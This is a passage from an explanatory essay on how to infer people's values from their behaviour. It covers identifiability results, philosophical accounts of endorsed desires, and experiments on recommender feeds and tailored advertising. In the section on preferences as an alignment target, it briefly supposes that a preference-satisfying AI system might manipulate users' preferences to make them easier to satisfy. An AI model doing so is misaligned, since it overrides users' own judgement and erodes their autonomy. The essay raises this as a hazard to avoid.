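The left side is called the log-odds. It is 0 when the person chooses each option half the time, and it rises as they choose option a more often.

### One click rate, many explanations

Suppose an app shows Ines an angry post about hospital managers next to an article on pensions every evening, and she opens the angry post 70% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If β is 1, the formula implies that the angry post is better for her by 0.85. If β is 2, the difference is only 0.42. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes, in a review of research on travel, that a change in the scale of the rewards can cancel out a change in noise, so choices alone don't determine either. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the angry post ranks higher for any positive β.

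The serious problem is that the formula treats errors as random. Headlines that provoke people push their choices in one direction, and a person may regret giving in to them. Adding such a pull gives

log-odds = liking + pull

where liking is β(U(a) − U(b)), as before. Any two numbers that add up to 0.85 fit Ines's clicks exactly. The last column of the table shows how often she would open the angry post if the pull disappeared.

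| Liking | Pull | Openings predicted | Openings without the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 70% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| −0.50 | 1.35 | 70% | 38% |

In the first row, the app serves Ines well by showing her more angry posts. In the last row, she would rather read about pensions, and every angry post makes her evening worse. Clicks from a million more evenings would measure the 0.85 more precisely but would not show which row is correct.

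An experiment that delayed Ines's choice would not settle the matter by itself. Suppose the app made her wait a minute before a post opened, and she then chose the angry one only half the time. The delay would have lowered the log-odds of that choice by 0.85, but it could have done so by weakening an impulse or by spoiling a pleasure, since a minute's wait also makes a good joke less enjoyable. To decide between these explanations, someone has to judge whether Ines's choice after a minute is more truly hers than her immediate one.

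### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The angry post illustrates a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone never determines which actions reflect a person's goals and which reflect errors. They also argued that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when several theories fit the data, does not solve the problem.

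They describe a person by a reward R, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. The behaviour is then

π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely and can predict every action, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must then recover both p and R from π, which is like having to identify two numbers from their product alone. If the product is 12, they could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4. The table gives five ways to explain everything Ines does, including her refusal of the temporary post.

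| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Security and time with her parents | Sensibly, with ordinary human weaknesses |
| Nothing | She behaves as she does whatever her goals are |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best next action |
| To avoid doing what she does | She always takes the worst next action |
| Insecurity and distance from her parents | The reverse of the sensible planner in the first row |

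All five make identical predictions. An assistant that accepted the last would look for temporary contracts abroad. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, with no assumptions about a person's rationality, any policy an assistant adopts could be at least half as bad for the person as the worst possible mistake.

The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a few lines to that program produces any of the three explanations in the middle of the table, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation in the last row is the one in the first row with two minus signs added, so its program is barely longer.

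The final step of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture, is that the sensible explanation is much longer than the three in the middle. They point out that it must specify in detail which behaviours are biases and how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. However, human behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like goals and biases, the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Even then, it would be so slightly shorter than the mirror image in the last row that the difference could depend on the programming language.

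Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that the result matters but does not justify radical scepticism. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. An AI system also needs such assumptions to infer people's goals.

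### Assumptions about mistakes

One option is to assume that people's errors have understandable causes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality, the idea that people make reasonable use of limited time, attention and computing power. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. This assumption rules out the mirror-image Ines, since nobody saves effort by systematically defeating their own goals. It also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, so Ines cancelling a news subscription after a week's reflection counts for more than her opening a post in half a second. That seems sensible for news, but it could underrate friendship for someone who deliberates at length about duties and enjoys friends without thinking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that explaining biases this way appears extremely difficult in practice.

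People's errors can even make their behaviour more informative, if the observer knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can walk towards either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational walker avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her route reveals nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic walker risks the hole to reach the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is too optimistic can infer her preference from her route.

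How much an observer can learn depends on what kind of error the person makes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero over time, it can identify the favourite genre but not how much the viewer likes the others. If it assumes that the viewer follows the exponential formula with increasingly accurate estimates, it can also recover the strength of each preference, because the viewer continues to choose options that are nearly as good as the favourite. Both assumptions could fit the same viewer's first hundred films, so those choices alone may not show which assumption is correct.

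Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data rather than assume them, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that unless the possible errors are limited in some way, the system may learn the wrong ones.

Language models have an advantage here because they learn from text in which people constantly describe actions as mistakes, temptations and regrets. Similarly, in Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences teach an algorithm to tell them apart, and it can then draw on all of psychology and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences so closely that the algorithm makes mistakes whenever it goes beyond the labelled examples. A model that learns people's assumptions about behaviour also learns their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann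 cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model's conclusion about what Ines really wants may depend on whose writing it was trained on.

### Comparing actions with approval, and asking

A second kind of evidence can help if its errors differ from those in behaviour. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences should affect both, but some biases mainly affect one. For example, people are less patient when they act than when they say how they would like to act. Where the two disagree, at least one must be biased.

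For the angry post, the app could ask Ines how often she would like to open it. Suppose she says 40% of the time. The log-odds of that answer are ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. If the answer reflects only her liking, the pull must be 0.85 + 0.41, or 1.26. The app could not separate liking from pull using clicks alone, however many it recorded.

This depends on the assumption that Ines's answer is accurate. Answering a question is also behaviour, and Armstrong notes that one could treat everything people say as strategic, like a dishonest politician's speech. Few people would go that far with Ines, but she might say 40% because it sounds better than 60%, and the app would then mistake part of her real liking for a pull. People can also change their answers after hearing a fluent explanation, as the disputes between language models and self-reports showed. Asking is still the most direct way to resolve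 the ambiguity, because it requires only the modest assumption that people usually know the answer and mean what they say.

### Wanting to want something

Even correctly separating a person's goals from their errors may not be enough to reveal their values, since people have desires they would rather not have. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to read an angry post, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

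His best-known examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to stay clean, and wants the second desire to win. The wanton has no view about which desire should win, and the willing addict is glad to be addicted. All three take the drug, so a perfect predictor of drug-taking would not distinguish them. A predictor that covered the rest of their lives would do better, because only the unwilling addict is likely to throw the drugs away or sign up for treatment. It could also predict how each would answer if asked about the addiction. But an assistant would still have to decide that the answer has more authority than the drug-taking.

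On Frankfurt's view, a person is represented by their second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. This fits addiction well, but second-order desires can also come from shame or upbringing. If Ines's parents taught her that rest is laziness, she may enjoy her free Sundays and wish that she didn't. An assistant that always followed her second-order desires would fill those Sundays with work. Yet her wish not to enjoy rest is not obviously wiser, or more her own, than her enjoyment of it.

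### What a fully informed person would want

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a different standard in the 1980s. Roughly, what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

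A perfect predictor of Lonnie's behaviour would predict that he drinks the milk. By Railton's standard, however, the useful prediction is what Lonnie would want for himself after learning the facts, and records of what he did without them may contain little evidence about that. Such predictions seem hard, because in the tests on new questions, language models did worst on judgements unlike those they had already seen.

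David Sobel, another philosopher, questioned in the 1990s whether a fully informed person is possible. To compare a quiet life near her parents with a life of travel, Ines would need to know what each is like from the inside. But after living many adventurous lives, she could no longer experience a quiet one as someone who had known nothing else. The order in which she learned about the lives might also affect her verdict. Even if she could forget each life before trying the next and then remember them all at once, it's not clear that the resulting person would still be Ines, or that the actual Ines should have to follow her advice. Sobel's objection matters more for decisions about what kind of life to lead than for Lonnie's case, which turns on a single fact about milk.

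### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists use a more practical version of the same idea. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no reason to believe such an agent exists.

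In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. People evidently feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Having just been given the mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

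Perhaps better reasoning would reveal what a person really prefers. To test this idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine whether health or enjoyment matters more, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for anyone to find.

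Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour can't identify the right way to separate goals from errors, but their result allows that there is one. Infante and colleagues go further and doubt that there always is. A perfect predictor would predict $3.12 for a student who is choosing and $7.12 for the same student who is selling, and it would have missed nothing. Similarly, Ines may simply like angry posts in the evening but not after a minute's wait. If so, dividing her log-odds into liking and pull would describe nothing real about her.

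Some errors are much clearer. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for the same electricity have made a mistake, because everyone can agree that paying less is better. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends purified preferences in general, arguing that rationality can be a standard of coherence rather than a process inside the head, which avoids assuming an inner agent. But it would be coherent to value the mug at either $3 or $7 in both situations, so coherence alone would not tell an assistant what to pay.

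### A good assistant instead of a satisfied preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong foundation for aligning AI systems (making them act as people want). They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often differently in different situations. A ranking of preferences leaves out those reasons, so a system can't use it alone to work out what the person would endorse in a new case. Ines's refusal of a temporary contract would imply different choices elsewhere depending on whether she was worried about money or about her parents. Sometimes a person's values don't produce a ranking at all. For example, people may be unable to say whether it is better to stay poor in a democracy or to emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom.

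Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming for informed preferences can deal with changes that come from learning facts, but that approach doesn't resolve cases where someone deliberately adopts a new way of life or gets used to an oppressive one. A system that aims to satisfy preferences might even change them to make them easier to satisfy. A perfect predictor would help it do this, because it could foresee which posts or suggestions would have that effect.

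They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants, and avoids carrying preferences from one situation to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people's values too.

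Such an assistant would treat a prediction of behaviour as information rather than an instruction. If it predicts that Ines will accept another weekend shift, it could remind her that she wanted her weekends free and leave the decision to her. Changing the target does not remove the need to infer values, because the assistant would still have to infer that she wanted free weekends. It does make a wrong inference less harmful, because Ines can correct the assistant before it acts.

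## Experiments comparing what people choose with what they endorse

The gap between behaviour and values matters more for an assistant if people's choices often differ from their considered wishes. Researchers have measured this difference mostly for phones, news and social media, where companies already use clicks to decide what to show people. The researchers compare what people do with what they say they want, or with what they arrange for themselves in advance. Neither is quite the same as an endorsed preference, which is one a person stands by on reflection. People can answer a survey without much thought, for example. Most of the studies concern preferences for particular apps, articles or posts, and only two measured Schwartz's values.

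### Phone use that people want to cut

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a field experiment on how much social media use comes from poor self-control. Their policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), describes 1,933 American adults who in 2020 installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

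Some participants could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day and blocked the app once they reached it. The limits were optional, but 89% of this group used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. This is better evidence of wanting to cut down than a survey answer. Ines might tell a researcher that she uses her phone too much just because everybody says so, but she probably wouldn't pay to have it blocked for that reason. But setting a limit and using the phone the next day are both choices, and behaviour alone doesn't settle which should count for more.

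Other participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that their use had partly been habit. Using both results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The estimate varied widely between participants. It was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%.

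The 48 minutes are more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed. One possible reason is that people set their limits too loosely, since Allcott and colleagues found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems. An ordinary app may remove even less time, because the survey guided participants to set limits that matched their stated ideal.

The overuse seems to do little harm on average. The model's estimate of the loss is $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents per hour of unwanted use. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group paid to cut down and by 0.04 in the group with limits, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. An assistant that blocked everyone's apps would help some people a lot but annoy the many who were content with their use.

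### Articles people would like to want

A recommender can also aim at what people wish they wanted. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having 898 people rate 52 news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used the ratings to train models of both kinds of preference. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said whether they would read 42 of the articles now or save them for later. The models used these answers to predict which of the other ten articles each person would most actually want to read, or would most ideally want to read. A control group got a random article instead.

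The two kinds of model often picked the same article. If the three groups were about equally large, the picks differed for just under 60% of people. The table covers only the 2,504 people for whom the picks differed. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
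| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The models of ideal preferences were more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the models of actual preferences were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. People who got their ideal article said they would pay 19% more per month for the service.

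Khambatta and colleagues conclude that users would be better off with ideal recommendations, but enjoyment is also a benefit, and the ideal articles provided less of it. Participants also had to read the recommended article, whereas outside the experiment a person can skip the finance tips and gain nothing from them. Someone who thinks she ought to want financial advice may, for that reason, report that it helped her. The question of whether people would return to the service is less prone to this problem, but the difference in answers was only 0.18 points.

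The experiment also shows that reactions to articles can help predict ideals as well as temptations. But the models could do this only because 898 other people had first stated their ideals, so the quality of the predictions depends on the quality of those answers.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines the same conflict in a real feed. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

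Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and its political tweets 0.18 lower. Both differences are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet the algorithm chose would sit at about the 43rd percentile of the chronological ones, where the 50th would mean no difference. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. They therefore spent longer on the site but got hardly more of what they said they wanted, and slightly less when it came to politics. The algorithm's political tweets differed much more in tone, expressing 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones.

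Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of about twenty collected. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers would also have seen fewer tweets from political opponents, though they might have welcomed civil ones if the small pool had contained more of them. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, but the researchers chose that rule, not the users.

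Prejudice does not always disappear when people think about what they want. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. In their own Twitter study, ranking this way increased people's exposure to their own political group, so some people may want to hear mainly from their own side even after thinking about it.

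### Followed accounts, likes and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their values instead of their opinions of single posts. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and had a language model score how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. Posts from the accounts people followed matched people's self-reported values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values.

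Both correlations are calculated across the nineteen values, so they partly reflect the ranking of values that most people share. The algorithm demoted posts about caring, a value that people in most countries rank near the top, so it would have conflicted with almost anyone's values. The −0.15 is therefore better evidence that the algorithm tended to demote what people in general say they value than that it misjudged individuals. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

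Some kinds of behaviour matched people's values much better than others:

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the algorithm may learn most from replies, the behaviour that fits people's values least. If Ines argues with angry posts about hospital managers, she may get more of them. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it comes from 149 people's 961 likes, reposts and replies, only about 65 of which were replies. But it suggests that anyone inferring values from traces should choose the traces carefully. Whom Ines follows and what she reposts are probably better evidence of her values than what she argues with.

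### Two selves and one click record

A platform run only to make its users happy could still misjudge what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because his guests have emptied it, when they were hoping he would take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. While still interested, the reflective self gets an average value v from each post, and after each post the interest continues with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. The averages are

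session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts Ines reads while she is still interested. The second covers the posts she scrolls through afterwards, which give her no benefit and each lower her welfare by W. If her expected welfare is negative, she doesn't open the app. The table sets W to 1 and shows what happens when the platform changes its posts.

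| Posts | p | q | v | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Harder to stop reading, but also better | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harder to stop reading | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop reading | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Three of the changes lengthen the average session from two posts to three. Two raise Ines's welfare by half and the third cuts it by half, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell the helpful changes from the harmful one. If it keeps making the posts harder to stop reading, her sessions get longer until the app is worth nothing to her, and beyond that point she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

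The model assumes that only the reflective self's welfare counts. It also gives no value to posts the impulsive self views after the reflective self has lost interest, although people may enjoy some of their idle scrolling. If they do, a longer session does less harm than the table indicates.

### Feeds that ask

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose which values their feed should promote. GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's nineteen values, and users set a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The post's score is

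w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each w is a slider setting and each v is the post's score for that value. Suppose Ines sets societal security to 1, stimulation to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about pension reform that scores 5 on security and 0 on stimulation gets 5 points. An angry post about hospital managers that scores 3 and 4 gets only 1, so it appears further down.

In one experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one ranked by X's algorithm and one that promoted a value they had rated highly on the PVQ. Participants identified the value-based feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, 250 people set sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed several did so about 62% of the time. But people can recognise a feed without preferring it. Each person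 used the system for one session, and the experiments did not test whether anyone would keep using it or felt better for it.

The order of posts in the users' feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. However, X's algorithm had already selected all the posts for engagement, and almost any ranking rule that ignores engagement would produce a correlation near zero. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that users are unhappy with X's ranking.

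The 47 people who could move all the sliders had completed the PVQ just before, yet their settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their PVQ scores. People can care about something without wanting to read about it. Ines may value security but be tired of news about burglaries, so an assistant that knew her values perfectly would still have to find out what she wants in her feed.

### A ten-day field test

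People rarely adjust such settings once the novelty wears off. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to solve this by asking people what they want while they scroll. Fifteen people used YouTube Shorts with a browser extension for ten days, and all could write down what they wanted to see more or less of. For eight of them, the extension also asked whether certain videos fitted these preferences and suggested new preferences. For example, it might suggest avoiding games after someone watched several gaming clips and then disliked one. The extension regularly steered YouTube's algorithm by simulating views and likes, and added or removed videos itself. The other seven people had to start any changes themselves.

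The eight prompted participants revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the seven in the comparison group made one revision between them. Videos that participants wanted to see made up 49% of the feed with prompting and 20% without. Barua and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the simulated views and likes, which the comparison group rarely triggered, so asking alone does not explain the gain. They call their results suggestive because the sample was small and came from one university. Participants wrote mainly about topics and seldom about compulsive use. A feed full of videos a person wants to see could still take up more time than they want to spend, which was the problem Allcott's participants had.

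Asking people what they want also requires effort from them. *Bonsai* (2025) studied 15 people who described the feeds they wanted in plain language on the social network Bluesky. They felt more in control, but some struggled with the work involved. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) was a much larger field experiment, which tested new rankings with 9,386 social media users. However, the researchers set the goals, such as reducing polarisation, so it did not test what happens when people choose for themselves.

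### When stated preferences mislead

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers, because answers have no consequences for the person giving them and may not predict what people do. Some answers are aspirations, and Ines may ask for long articles on pension reform but never open them. Other answers are what people think they ought to say. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to give such answers by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for an invented person. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources, and the feeds they designed favoured accuracy and diversity. Designing for somebody else may not remove the pressure, though, because people can be more high-minded on a stranger's behalf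 than on their own. Kim and colleagues also excluded people who showed no gap between what they said and what they read, so their interviews can't show how common the gap is.

Stated preferences can also be incomplete without being dishonest. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the topics that 698 news readers said interested them with those they clicked on most. The most-clicked topic was on the reader's stated list 77% of the time, but the two lists overlapped little overall, with an average score of 0.23 (shared topics divided by all topics on either list). Someone who lists three topics and mostly reads three, with one in common, would score 0.20. Much of the reading outside people's stated interests may have nothing to do with weak will. For example, many people read about an earthquake when it happens, though few would list earthquakes as an interest.

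Treating every click outside Ines's list as a lapse would therefore be as wrong as treating every click as a sign of what she wants. An assistant could learn more by letting her try a change and asking again later. If she still wants fewer angry posts after a month without them, her answer is better evidence than a resolution made on a bad evening. Allcott's experiment offers some support for this approach. The group with limits kept its use down for the full 12 weeks, which would be surprising if the limits had reflected only a passing resolution.

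## Experiments on persuasion tailored to inferred traits

A feed can work against people's wishes unintentionally, but campaigns and companies can do so deliberately. Many people fear that AI could use a person's values to persuade them to do almost anything. Such persuasion requires three steps to succeed. Suppose a recruitment agency wants Ines to take a temporary contract. It first has to infer from her traces that she values security. It then has to write an advert that makes the contract look safe, perhaps by saying that the hospital has renewed every such contract for ten years. Finally, the advert has to change what Ines does, and she may ignore it even if it suits her well.

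Psychological targeting means tailoring a message to a trait or value that the sender believes the recipient has. Experiments seldom test the whole process. Many take people's traits or opinions from their own answers instead of inferring them from behaviour. Hardly any measure values, so the evidence on values is mostly indirect.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Tailoring a message is not wrong in itself. A friend who wants Ines to insure her income will talk about security because she cares about it, and Ines can check whether the policy is any good. Persuasion in this sense gives people considerations they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation gets around their judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness such as loneliness. The agency would be manipulating Ines if it invented the ten years of renewals, or if it held the advert back until her messages showed that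 she was alone and frightened about money.

*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* draws the line elsewhere, calling it "arguably" manipulative to match messages to someone's personality without their awareness or control. That would cover the agency's advert even if every word were true, because Ines would not know why she was seeing it. But telling her might not change much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested political adverts matched to people's openness, as measured by a questionnaire, and the matched adverts kept an advantage despite the warnings. Perhaps people found these adverts more convincing, in which case a warning gave them no reason to change their minds and the adverts were not manipulative. Or the adverts may have been manipulative, working on something that people cannot correct for even when they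 know about it.

### Adverts matched to a single like

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested all three steps, inferring personality from traces and measuring what people bought. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked, but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find likes that went with especially high or low scores on a trait. For example, fans of the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and people who had liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers inferred each person's trait from a single like.

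One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women, with some adverts written for extraverts and others for introverts. Another advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people, with separate adverts for people high and low in openness. The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Product and audience | Advert written for this audience | Advert written for the opposite audience |
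|---|---|---|
| Beauty, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crosswords, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crosswords, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a beauty advert matched to their inferred traits were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one. The ratio for the crossword app was 1.31. The beauty advert's effect amounted to only about five extra purchases per 100,000 women.

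A mismatched advert is also a weak comparison, because no advertiser would choose to send one. The realistic alternative to tailoring is to send everyone the better of the two adverts. The beauty retailer's better advert was the one for introverts, which sold to 13.6 women per 100,000 across both audiences, compared with 15.1 for matched adverts. Tailoring therefore increased sales by about 11%, all of it among extraverts, where the difference between the adverts could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the advert for low openness did at least as well as the other in both audiences, so tailoring was no better than sending that advert to everyone.

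A third campaign promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were fairly introverted on average. An advert about winding down after a hard day led to about 15% more installs than the company's usual one, which promised intense action. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so some of the difference may be due to the calmer advert appealing more to people in general, although Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this doesn't fully explain it.

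They consider their results conservative, since a full history of likes would identify people's traits more accurately than a single like. But they also chose likes from the extremes of each trait, which made the task easier. An advertiser who wanted to reach everyone would have to include people with near-average traits. The adverts may also have suited other tastes that fans of *Stargate* share, rather than their introversion.

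### Facebook decides who sees an advert

Dean Eckles and colleagues made the more basic objection that Facebook's algorithms could have distorted the comparison. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook selects who in that audience sees the advert, favouring people likely to respond. Suppose younger extraverts are more likely to click on the lively beauty advert, so Facebook shows it mainly to them. If younger women also buy more cosmetics, the lively advert will sell better to extraverts even if its wording makes no difference.

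*Reply to Eckles et al* accepts that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argues that they are highly unlikely to explain these results. An algorithm that was just good at finding buyers for one of the adverts would have raised that advert's sales in both audiences, which would not look like an effect of matching. The algorithm could still have found better buyers for whichever advert matched, as in the example. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where the matched advert reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the mismatched one only 8,926. Unequal numbers don't bias a comparison of rates, but they are a reminder that people were not randomly assigned to adverts.

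Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that even when advertisers use a platform's own newer tools for comparing adverts, the platform still shows each advert to a different mix of users. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each person to a message at random, but the setting is then less natural.

### Cambridge Analytica in proportion

The best-known attempt at psychological targeting was by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, built a personality quiz app that about 300,000 Facebook users took. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million people in total. Kogan's company used Facebook likes to predict personality traits and supplied data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica's parent company.

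Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined 31 servers and over 300,000 documents in its investigation of Cambridge Analytica. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) describes methods much less remarkable than the company's reputation. The company's analysts mostly used free, widely available software. Their models had some success with people whose data they were trained on, but accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The company advertised that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thinks may have been an exaggeration.

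The regulator suspects that campaigns used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine whether Kogan's data served any specific part of a campaign. It also concluded that the data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because it covered American voters. The case is strong evidence that a company could obtain personal data about millions of people who had never opened the app, but it provides almost no evidence about persuasion, because the investigation examined how the company handled data and did not measure whether any advert changed a vote.

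### What wrong guesses cost

Accuracy matters to a persuader because a wrong guess can do worse than no guess. Suppose a message that matches the recipient's values gains d compared with a general message, and a mismatched one loses d. If the sender guesses correctly with probability p, the expected gain is

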